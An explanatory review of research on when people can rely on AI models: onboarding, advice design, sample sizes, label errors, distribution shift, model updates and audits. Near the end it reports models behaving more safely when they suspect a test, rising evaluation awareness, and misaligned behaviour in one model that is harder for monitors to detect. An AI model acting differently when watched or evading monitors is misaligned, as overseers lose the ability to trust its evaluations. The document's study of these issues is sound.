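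Current models still fail at some tasks that people find easy, and these failures might make people less willing to use a model than failures on hard tasks would. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested this with 577 US adults. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them, which were either the simplest or the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, knowing they would earn 50 cents if it produced the right diagram.

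Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Errors on simple diagrams lowered bids by only about a cent more than errors on complex ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept strange errors if the pattern is easy to see, and in this experiment both patterns were equally easy to see. That explanation would fit the results with Marvin, where simple rules were easier to learn.

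Bids were also only slightly lower when the tool failed more often. A 50-cent reward is worth 45 cents on average if the tool succeeds nine times in ten, and 25 cents if it succeeds five times in ten. That is a difference of 20 cents, but the bids fell by only 6 cents. Participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, so they may have doubted their own chances even with a reliable tool.

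### A short course with examples

Onboarding is meant to replace trial and error with a short course before people start working with a model. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) tried this in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, using questions about Wikipedia passages. They simulated an AI with the clearest possible error boundary, always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others.

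An algorithm picked nine teaching examples, each from a different topic. Fifty participants answered each one, saw whether they and the AI were right, and looked at two contrasting examples and a list of typical words. They then wrote a rule about when to trust the AI. In a 15-question test afterward, they could answer each question themselves or let the AI answer, without seeing its answer first.

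Only 25 of the 50 participants wrote accurate rules. Another 14 wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow or about the wrong thing, such as "AI is good at people" when it was good at musicians. The other 11 wrote something irrelevant. The researchers scored answers from 0 to 100 by how many words they shared with the correct answer. Participants with accurate rules averaged 62.8, and the rest averaged 53.5.

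This difference doesn't show that the rules helped. The AI was right on 7 of each participant's 15 questions, so participants who handed questions over to it at random would score about 47 on them. Those with accurate rules scored only slightly better, 53.4, on the questions they handed over, although following such rules closely should have produced a far higher score. Most of their lead came from questions they answered themselves, where they scored 73.9 and the others scored 60.6. They may have been more careful readers, which would also explain why they wrote better rules.

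Overall, the 50 participants scored 58.2, only slightly more than the 57.6 scored by a group that had no course, and the course did not produce a better team. The group without the course could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it, so the course may have made up for not having that information.

### Giving people the descriptions

Half the participants could not describe the regions, so in a 2023 study Mozannar and colleagues gave people descriptions generated by IntegrAI. Each lesson began with an example from one region. After answering it, participants learned who had been right and saw the region's description, the accuracy of people and of the model there, advice to use or ignore the model, and a gallery of other cases. They then repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

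The researchers also tested live recommendations. Whenever a new case fell inside a region, the screen showed the region's description and advice next to the model's answer. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions.

| | Traffic lights in blurred images | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 79.0 | 72.9 |
| People alone | 78.5 | 52.8 |
| People with the model | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| With onboarding | 82.6 | 74.4 |
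| With onboarding and recommendations | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| With recommendations only | 81.4 | 69.8 |
| With a simpler course | 80.4 | not tested |

In the traffic light task, each condition had 50 participants, who judged 20 images each. The model was Faster R-CNN, an object detector designed in 2015. Onboarding raised accuracy by 5.4 points compared with using the model without lessons, and the difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Onboarded participants also did better than the model alone.

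It is less clear which part of the course helped. The simpler course gave practice and feedback on examples from Domino's regions, with no descriptions. Its results were not significantly better than those from working without lessons, and Mozannar and colleagues take this as a sign that IntegrAI's regions added something beyond practice. But the two courses' results differ by only 2.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.9, so the experiment can't show whether one course works better than the other.

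Adding live recommendations to onboarding did not help, and it raised the time per image from 5.9 to 7.6 seconds. Participants who received both onboarding and recommendations used the model's answer on 66.5% of images, compared with 25.5% after onboarding alone, and their accuracy was close to the model's. The recommendations may have led them to follow the model too often.

On the exam questions, where the model was GPT-3.5-turbo, onboarding had no effect. Recommendations alone added 6 seconds per question and lowered accuracy by about 5 points, though the drop in accuracy was not significant after correction. Mozannar and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of benefit. The model was 20 points more accurate than people, so there were few questions where they should overrule it. It also gave a one-sentence reason for each answer, and some of these already included a warning that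 the question lacked the necessary information.

Every group, including those without lessons, first read a card with general facts about the model. The study therefore measures what the lessons add to the card, and a comparison with people who know nothing about the model might show a larger gain. The card listed the model's accuracy as 86% on images with no traffic lights and 62% on images with one to four. Participants could not use those figures, because their task was to decide whether an image contained a traffic light. They could use the card's figure of 83% accuracy on images without cars.

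*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) proposes a similar aid. Developers often discover during testing how a system performs on particular groups of cases, and they can pass this on to users as "behavior descriptions". Mozannar and colleagues note that the study used simulated models and descriptions. This set-up can test whether people use an accurate description well, but a real developer would first have to find one.

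### Advice that agrees and advice that corrects

A model's strengths can help people only if they are willing to listen to it. Earlier experiments suggest that people trust a model less if it contradicts them when they feel sure. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) describes the resulting trade-off. A model that agrees with people earns their trust but corrects few of their mistakes, while one that specialises in their weak spots may contradict them so often on other problems that they stop listening.

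Their theory assumes that people keep their own answer whenever they feel confident enough. On other cases, they adopt the model's answer with probability

r = 1 − share of confident cases on which the model disagrees with them

Suppose a person working alone gets 60% of the cases they are unsure about right. One model gets 90% of those cases right but disagrees with the person on 40% of the cases they are confident about. The person therefore follows its advice only 60% of the time when unsure, and their accuracy on those cases is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78%. A second model always agrees with the person when they are confident but gets only 70% of the unsure cases right. The person always follows it when unsure, and scores 70%. If the person could get the second model's answers when confident and the first model's when unsure, they would get 90% of the unsure cases right.

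A single model generally can't do both of these things, agree with people where they are confident and be as accurate as possible where they are not, because training it to agree moves it away from the settings that make it most accurate in the cases where they need help. For a simple type of model, Amin, Yin and Khanna prove that the resulting loss of accuracy can grow without limit as the model approaches the greatest possible agreement. They therefore train two models, one for each goal, and show the answer of whichever model is more confident in a given case. This doesn't require measuring how confident the person is.

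The test used 4,054 photographs of everyday objects, which people usually recognise, and dog breeds, which people often confuse. People alone were right on 65.1%. The team was right on 69.1% with a standard model's advice and 75.1% with the switching system. A single model trained for the best team result reached 70.9%.

No live participants made these team decisions. The researchers estimated people's answers and confidence from a pilot study, then simulated their responses to advice using the same reliance rule that the method assumes, so the test can't show whether real people would trust the switching system more. The system's advice alone was also right 82.6% of the time, so a team that always followed it would have done 7.5 points better than the simulated team. Much of the team's gain may simply come from better advice.

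Another drawback of agreeing with people, which the theory leaves out, is that the first model learns to repeat their confident answers even when they are wrong. This does no harm in the simulation, because confident people ignore contrary advice anyway, but a real doctor might have taken a second look if the model had disagreed. People also come to trust the first model because it agrees with them, and that trust is no evidence that the other model's advice is good.

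Another approach is to let the model make the kinds of mistake that people can catch. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this by asking participants to judge from video clips whether blood in a mouse's brain vessels was flowing or had stalled. Each participant received advice from one of three simulated assistants that were equally accurate but made different kinds of error. Participants were better at recognising flowing vessels than stalled ones, so they could reject many false alarms. An assistant that missed few stalls but raised more false alarms therefore suited them well.

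The benefit also depended on participants' skill. Novices improved with the assistant's advice but remained less accurate than the assistant, and the most skilled participants could generally tell when to follow the advice. Results varied most among people about as accurate as the assistant, some of whom did worse with its advice.

### When advice helps and when it harms

A person who trusts a model the right amount can still misjudge how much its agreement should raise their confidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and a model each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If one flags a patient, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If both do, and their errors are independent, it is 83%. But if both reacted to the same shadow on the same X-ray,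 the second flag may add nothing. A doctor who treated the flags as independent would then be far too confident, because the chance of disease could still be 6.5%.

Under common ways of measuring error, the gain from advice equals the value of the new information minus the cost of using it badly. When the second is larger, people do worse with the model than without it. To work out when this happens, the researchers assume that a person and a model each estimate an unknown quantity from a limited set of clues. The overlap λ is the share of the model's clues that the person already has. Let p, h and a be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, of the person's clues and of the model's, where higher precision means less noise. The average squared error is 1 / (p + h) for the person alone and 1 / (p + a) for the model alone. For a person who has the model's advice but treats it as independent,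 it is

1 / T + 2λa / T², where T = p + h + a

The second term is the penalty for overlap. The table shows who makes the smallest error when p and h are both 1, in which case a model with a = 1 is exactly as good as the person.

| Overlap λ | Person alone is best | Person with advice is best | Model alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Never | a below 2.56 | a above 2.56 |
| 2/3 | a below 0.67 | a from 0.67 to 1.11 | a above 1.11 |
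| 4/5 | a below 1 | Never | a above 1 |

Even a weak model helps when its clues overlap little with the person's, but it does harm when they overlap more, because the person then learns little new and counts the shared clues twice. At an overlap of 4/5, advice never gives the best result, so the better party should decide alone. In every row, the model should take over once it is good enough, because the person's double counting spoils its advice.

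That last result holds only if people never learn to use advice better. Someone who allowed correctly for the overlap would never do worse than they would without advice, or worse than the model. With an overlap of 2/3 and a model as good as the person, advice lowers the error from 0.50 to 0.48 if the person double counts and to 0.45 if they don't, so double counting loses more than half of the possible gain.

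This is a theory without an experiment, and overlap is hard to measure in practice. But it does suggest a kind of training that the onboarding studies did not test. Those studies taught people where the model tends to be right, but a doctor would also need to know which evidence the model has used. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues propose interfaces that separate what is new in the model's advice from what the doctor already knows.

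## Whether good past performance shows reliability

A team tests a model on 600 daytime images, finds that it labels 95% of them correctly, and lets it label all daytime images from then on. The team reasons that new images will be like the tested ones, so the model will do well on them too.

This reasoning depends on several assumptions. The team must not have picked the region because of a lucky score, and it must have tested enough cases. The recorded answers must be right and cover all the relevant cases. New daytime images must resemble the old ones, and the model and the person must stay much the same. The model must also behave in actual use as it did in the test. Any of these assumptions can fail on its own, and each failure needs a different remedy.

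### Regions picked for a lucky score

Suppose a program divides 2,000 cases into 50 clusters of 40, and the model's true accuracy is 85% in every cluster. No cluster is a real strength. Even so, any given cluster has about a 4.9% chance of scoring 38 or more out of 40, and the chance that at least one of the 50 does so is

1 − (1 − 0.049)^50 ≈ 92%

On average, two or three clusters will get at least 38 out of 40 correct. Anyone who reports only those clusters will claim at least 95% accuracy when their true accuracy is 85%.

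A team can avoid this by searching for regions in one set of cases and measuring them on another, as Johnson and colleagues did when they checked people's descriptions of weak regions on new photographs. On 40 fresh cases, a cluster that did well only by luck will score 34 on average. The fresh cases no longer give a fair test if the team also uses them to choose regions. Measuring all 50 clusters on them and keeping the best repeats the original mistake, as does moving a region's border after seeing the result.

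A team that tests several regions also has to correct for the number of tests. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the accepted risk of a false finding by that number. To keep the overall risk at 5% across 50 clusters, the team has to test each cluster at the 0.1% level. But a model with 85% accuracy gets all 40 cases right 0.15% of the time, so even a perfect score would not pass.

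A better method is to use the first set to narrow the search to, say, three candidates and test only those on fresh cases. Each then has to pass at the 1.7% level, which takes at least 39 right answers out of 40. But this test misses many real strengths. A region with a true accuracy of 95% would pass only about 40% of the time. With 200 fresh cases per region instead of 40, it would almost always pass.

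### How many cases are enough

A model with a true error rate of 5% has a 4.6% chance of making no errors in 60 independent trials (0.95^60). Sixty correct answers out of 60 therefore rule out error rates above about 5%, at 95% confidence, but not a rate of 4%. As a rule of thumb, after n trials without an error, the upper limit on the error rate at this confidence level is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 trials without an error, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. A single error in 60 trials raises the upper limit from 5% to nearly 8%.

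Related cases are weaker evidence of reliability than independent ones. Suppose the 60 trials are five scans from each of 12 patients, and the model gets either all of a patient's scans right or all of them wrong. Then only 12 trials are independent, and the error rate could be as high as 22%. Trials are also related in *GlobeBench* (2026), a test of how well language models predict what an action will do in a simulated environment. Twenty models answered every item, so the analysis allows for correlation between answers to the same item.

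Repeated runs on one case show how consistent a model is on that case, but not how it will do on others. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measured this consistency at the three difficulty levels of GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents. For most agents, consistency rose or fell steadily as the tasks got harder, so you can't infer much about an agent's consistency on hard tasks from its consistency on easy ones.

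When all the possible cases can be listed, a team can test every one. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) measures a model's "zero-error horizon", the largest problem size up to which it makes no errors. Answering without written reasoning, GPT-5.2 got all 15,876 products of numbers up to 126 right. It then gave 10,314 for 127 × 82 instead of 10,414. If that were its only error among the products of numbers up to 127, a random sample of 60 products would have a 0.4% chance of including it.

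A complete test like this one covers only the exact question wording it uses. Sato found that a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, made no errors up to size 15 with one wording but failed at size 13 with another. A larger version's horizon ranged from 26 to 43 across five wordings. Sato suggests testing several wordings and using the lowest result when safety matters.

### Errors in the answer key

A score measures agreement with the recorded answers, some of which may be wrong. If 5% of the recorded answers are wrong, a model that agrees with 95% of them could be perfect, disagreeing only with the wrong ones. It could also be wrong on 10% of the cases, if it repeats all of those mistakes and makes its own on another 5%.

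*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) checked 15 older benchmarks on which models already scored highly. Many people blame the remaining errors on bad questions. The researchers gave each question to several models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. In a sample of 300 simple arithmetic word problems from the SVAMP benchmark, they removed 27 badly written questions and corrected three of the benchmark's answers. On most of the benchmarks, faulty questions and answers like these explained more than half of the models' apparent failures.

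The rest were real failures, and some followed a pattern. When a question asked which of two events came second, several models named the first event more than 85% of the time. Bad labels had helped hide this weakness. The method can't find a wrong label that every model agrees with.

Grading errors can also make a model look worse than it is. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* used only 26 tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, because an earlier check had found grading errors in other tasks. Many agents looked more reliable on the 26 tasks than on the full set.

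### Outcomes that nobody sees

Some cases never get a label because past human decisions left their outcomes unobserved. Alur and colleagues mention this as the selective labels problem.

Suppose a bank wants to know whether a model can decide on loans for people with a short credit history. Of 1,000 such applicants, loan officers approved 400, and 20 of those defaulted. The model would have approved all 1,000. On the 400 loans with known outcomes, it appears to be right 95% of the time. But nobody knows how many of the other 600 applicants would have defaulted, so the default rate among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 2%, if none of them would have, to 62%, if all of them would have. If 30% of them would have defaulted, the overall rate is 20%, four times the 5% rate among the approved loans.

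Adjusting for income and other recorded facts may not solve this. An officer might have approved one applicant and rejected another with identical records because only the first had a good explanation for a missed payment. The approved applicants are then safer than the rejected ones for reasons missing from the data.

Selective labels also distort the comparison between the officers and the model. The record shows which of the officers' loans went bad but not which of the applicants they refused would have repaid, so we can't tell from it whether they were right to refuse.

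The most direct remedy is to approve a random sample of the people the officers would reject. If the bank lends to 60 of the 600 and 18 default, the estimated default rate is 30%, with a standard error of about 6 points. This estimate costs the bank whatever it loses on the 18 bad loans. In bail decisions, the equivalent would be to release people whom a judge considers dangerous, which few courts would accept.

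If cases are assigned to judges or loan officers at random, researchers can instead compare strict decision-makers with lenient ones. A lenient officer's records include outcomes for some applicants whom a strict officer would have turned down. But researchers still can't see what would have happened to applicants whom every officer turns down.

### The same name for different cases

The contents of a well-tested region can change while its name stays the same. Suppose again that all 30 of the model's errors on the 600 daytime images come from 40 pictures taken into a low sun. These make up about 7% of the daytime images, but in winter their share rises to 30%. If the model still gets a quarter of them right, its daytime accuracy drops from 95% to 77.5%, which is below the person's 80% if the person does as well as before. Once low sun appears in more than about 27% of the daytime images,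 giving them all to the model leads to more errors than giving them all to the person.

A region's accuracy is the average over the kinds of case it contains:

accuracy in the region = Σ (share of each kind × accuracy on that kind)

If the team knows which kinds of image matter and can recognise them, it can recalculate the average accuracy whenever the share of each kind changes. But if the accuracy on one kind changes, for example because a new camera handles glare differently, the team needs to measure it again using new images with known answers.

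A model's accuracy can depend on a difference that users can't see in advance. In *GlobeBench*, GPT-5.5 was right on 86.5% of the items where the action failed or was blocked, and on 18.8% of those where it succeeded. The model would score 73% if failed or blocked actions made up 80% of the items, but 32% if they made up 20%. Nobody can sort the items this way beforehand, because whether the action succeeds is part of the answer. A user would see the score drop sharply even though the questions looked much the same.

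The best protection is to test on a sample from the new setting. Lai and colleagues found that a moderation model that works well with people's keyword rules on Wikipedia may gain little from such rules on Reddit. A few hundred labelled Reddit comments would be enough to show this before anyone relied on the model there. A team can also include the test conditions in the region's definition, for example by writing "daytime images from these cameras between March and September" instead of "daytime images", which makes a narrower claim that the test supports.

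### Updates to the model and changes in the person

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who uses a model to predict which patients will return to hospital. The model is 95% accurate, and after a year the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a model that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and keeps trusting the predictions for those patients.

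The researchers measure how well an update preserves what users have learned:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version gets right

A value of 1 means that the update introduces no new errors. The formula averages over all cases, so it can hide the doctor's problem. The new model is wrong on only 2% of patients, so its compatibility is at least 1 − 2/95, or about 98%. But if elderly patients are a fifth of the total and all the errors fall on them, the new model is wrong on about one in ten of them. The team should therefore calculate compatibility separately for each region where people rely on the model.

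Bansal and colleagues tested the effect on people with the assembly-line game and its AI assistant, Marvin. After 75 of the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For one group of workers, the update only removed errors. If Marvin had failed on blue squares, for example, it might now fail only on small blue squares. These workers earned more than they would have without the update. For another group, the update made Marvin fail on objects it used to get right. Those workers earned less than if Marvin had stayed at 80%, because they had to relearn when to trust it.

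The loss shrank as workers learned, but in the game they saw the result of every decision immediately. A doctor might wait a month to find out whether a patient came back.

Ordinary retraining can introduce many new errors. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers on 200 examples and again on 5,000, to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital. The second version was always better, but compatibility ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. They propose adding a penalty to the training objective:

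new objective = ordinary loss + λ × ordinary loss on cases that the old version got right

A larger λ penalizes new errors more heavily than errors the old version also made. In tests of one type of classifier, some compatibility was possible with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility could reduce accuracy a lot. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (Martinez, Gal and colleagues, 2020) fitted the objective to individual users, which improved the trade-off by about 20% on average and by up to 300% for some users.

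A team that can't retrain its model can still use a fixed version and repeat the test for each region before switching to a new version. It can reuse the old human answers as long as the people's skills haven't changed.

Skills may well change once the work is divided. Someone who labels only night images could get better at them through practice, or worse from seeing nothing else. They would also lose practice on daytime images, which matters if the model breaks down and someone has to take over. The experiments on onboarding and on dividing questions by confidence tested people in short sessions, so they can't show which of these effects is larger.

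In the day/night example, dividing the work no longer improves accuracy if the person's accuracy at night falls from 85% to 65%, the model's level. A team can check for such a drop by mixing night images with known answers into the person's work. Occasionally giving the person a batch of daytime images would show whether they could still take over the daytime work.

### Tests and working conditions

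A test shows what a person or model did under particular conditions. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, draws on a distinction from linguistics and psychology. Competence is what a system knows or can do, and performance is how it behaves when it has to use that ability. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at objects that seem to float than at objects resting on a surface. They probably understand something about falling but lack the motor control to show it.

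Machines can also fail a test for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested. Some image classifiers confidently labelled a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle". They had to choose from a fixed list of labels that didn't include "black and white bars". When people had to choose from such labels, they agreed with the machines more often than chance.

Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons fairer. Researchers can give the machine human limits, such as blurred vision, or give people the machine's limits, such as a fixed list of answers. Where neither works, they can adapt the task to each side. Some differences remain even after these adjustments. Nine image-recognition networks could learn to tell whether two shapes touched but did little better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, which people find easy.

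A person or model can also perform well without the expected competence. The horse classifier studied by Lapuschkin and colleagues did well on many horse pictures because it recognised a source tag. A person and a model with the same score in a region may have reached it in different ways, and may respond differently when the cases change.

A test can be unfair to people or AI models and still be the right guide for dividing work, as long as the limits that make it unfair will also exist at work. Otherwise, its results can mislead. For example, Geirhos and colleagues showed people each image for a fifth of a second, but someone labelling images for a living can look for longer.

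People can also receive too much credit. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns of "anthropofabulation", the habit of scoring machines against an inflated idea of what humans can do. Measuring real people on the same cases avoids this.

For language models, the settings can matter more than the choice of model. In *KCSAT-ML*, Park, Kim and Kim (2026) gave models 339 mathematics problems from South Korea's college entrance exam. GPT-5.1 solved 8.8% of them when it answered immediately and 93.2% when it reasoned at length first. So a model that is reliable on a type of problem when it reasons at length may fail at most of those problems when it answers immediately.

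A model's published results often come from different settings. In OpenAI's *GPT 5 6 August Updates*, the safety results come from the lowest reasoning settings, which match most use, while the capability results come from the highest, to estimate the upper limit. The software around a model also affects its scores. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments, with one set of supporting software and 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

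A model can behave differently when it describes an action than when it carries the action out. *SayDo* (2026) gave six models the same hazards in several forms, from imagined situations in a chat to controlling a simulated robot step by step. On a task called "Culture spill", models acted unsafely in 37% of the imagined episodes and 98% of the simulated ones. The simulated version has only 40 episodes and the imagined one has 60, so the two figures probably don't cover the same models. But even if all the unsafe imagined episodes came from the models in the simulation, those models would have acted unsafely in at most 55% of their imagined episodes. The unsafe rate rose by 25 to 37 percentage points on four of the other five tasks and stayed low on the fifth.

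A model may also act differently because it recognises a test. OpenAI's November 2026 system card, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. In *SayDo*, three models often mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and all three acted unsafely less often in those episodes, by 15 points for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 13 for Kimi K3 and 6 for Qwen3.8-27B. This doesn't prove that awareness made them more careful, since some tasks may both look more like tests and be easier to handle safely.

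The best remedy is to test the model with the same settings, software and kinds of request as in real use. A team can also run the model on live cases for a while without acting on its answers, then compare its answers with what people decide and what happens later.

### Errors on easy tasks

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested the common assumption that a model which solves hard problems can be trusted with easy ones. They gave 32 models from three families, up to GPT-4, addition problems, anagrams, geography and science questions, and practical jobs such as reformatting data. For each item, they estimated how likely people thought an average person was to fail.

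Items that people considered harder were also harder for the models, so human judgement was a useful guide to difficulty. But the models were rarely fully reliable, even on easy items. The main exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. GPT-4 improved over its predecessor mostly on items of medium or high difficulty.

Newer models also declined fewer questions and gave plausible wrong answers instead. People judging the answers often accepted wrong ones. Only easy additions and a wider range of anagrams were reasonably safe, because those answers are simple to check.

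The "easy" questions in this study were only relatively easy. People estimated that 92% of average people would fail a question about the largest city near Toronto, so some of the geography failures were on questions few people could answer. The study also excluded models that reason at length or use tools, which are now used for much of the work.

Later studies found that errors on easy tasks had become rarer but had not disappeared. In early 2025, Vendrow and colleagues gave models a sentence saying that stirring coffee with a pen was a bad idea "because it got full of ink", and asked whether "it" meant the pen or the coffee. Most of the models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, failed to give the right answer, which is the coffee. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) used puzzles that ask for words meeting certain spelling rules.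 More than 80% of people found words such as "data" and "papa", but the models missed them over 92% of the time. In January 2026, Sato found that GPT-5.2 often misjudged whether a short string of brackets was balanced, even when it reasoned first.

The Korean exam measures difficulty better because it comes with the actual error rates of hundreds of thousands of students. With reasoning, the strongest model that Park and colleagues tested, Gemini 3 Pro, solved 99.4% of the problems, so the gap that Zhou and colleagues saw had almost closed for this kind of task. Reasoning also caused some weaker models to make new errors. Among the 204 problems that fewer than 60% of students got wrong, Qwen3-VL-32B failed 11 that it had solved without reasoning. Those 11 are only 5% of the 204, but they are about half of the roughly 22 problems, out of all 339, that the model had solved without reasoning.

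Two versions of a model can also improve in different places, even when they reach similar overall accuracy. Park and colleagues measured the share of problems on which a model did worse than the students, and how much reasoning reduced it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share fell 24 points more on hard problems than on easy ones, while for Claude Sonnet 4 it fell 4 points more on the easy ones.

A model's own judgment of what is easy may be no more reliable. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), language models rated the difficulty of problems from a graduate economics exam without solving them. They could identify the hardest problems, but otherwise their ratings hardly matched their success. Adding a misleading detail did the most damage on the problems they had rated easy. A person's or model's sense of what is easy can suggest where the model might be reliable, but its reliability there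 still needs to be tested.

### Monitoring and random audits

A model can pass every test in a region and fail there later, so the team has to keep checking. In a random audit, the team draws a small share of the cases the model has decided and has people work out the correct answers. Suppose the model labels 10,000 daytime images a week, and the team audits 100 of them. If the error rate is still the 5% found in testing, the audit will find five errors on average. At that rate, investigating whenever there are ten or more errors would lead to a false alarm in about 3% of weeks.

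If the true error rate doubles to 10%, the audit has a 55% chance of detecting the increase in any given week. The chance of detecting it within three weeks is about 91%, but the model will have made about 500 extra errors in each of those weeks. A larger audit would find the problem sooner but take more work.

The team has to choose cases to audit at random. If it checks only complaints, it will miss errors that nobody noticed, and if it checks only the model's least confident answers, it will miss confident mistakes. Auditors should also answer before they see the model's answer, because people readily adopt wrong suggestions. To know whether dividing the work still improves results, the team needs answers from both the person and the model on the audited cases, including some that the rule assigned to the person.

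An audit has an advantage over any test before deployment if the team picks the cases after the model has answered, because nothing in a case can then reveal that someone will check it.

Automatic monitoring takes less work because it doesn't need correct answers. Software can track the share of images with low sun, for example, or how often the model and the person disagree. This detects changes in the cases, but not changes in the correct answers to cases that look the same, as when fraudsters copy the habits of honest customers. Developers can also monitor the model's behaviour, as OpenAI does for signs of misalignment whenever outside users have GPT-6 Astra use tools. The company reports that such behaviour is harder for a monitor to detect in this model than in the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

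An audit can't catch a model's error if the auditor makes the same mistake. In Shi and colleagues' data, people and the model were both wrong on 22% of items. An audit of approved loans also can't find the good applicants whom the bank turned away.

Audits are also likely to miss rare failures. Suppose ten of the 10,000 images each week show a situation in which the model always fails. A weekly audit of 100 random images has about a 10% chance of including at least one of them, and one more error would be hard to notice. The team can audit more of the images that look unusual or dangerous, but only if it knows what to look for. If the model makes one fatal mistake in every 100,000 images, it will make one about every ten weeks, but the audit will include one only about every 19 years on average.
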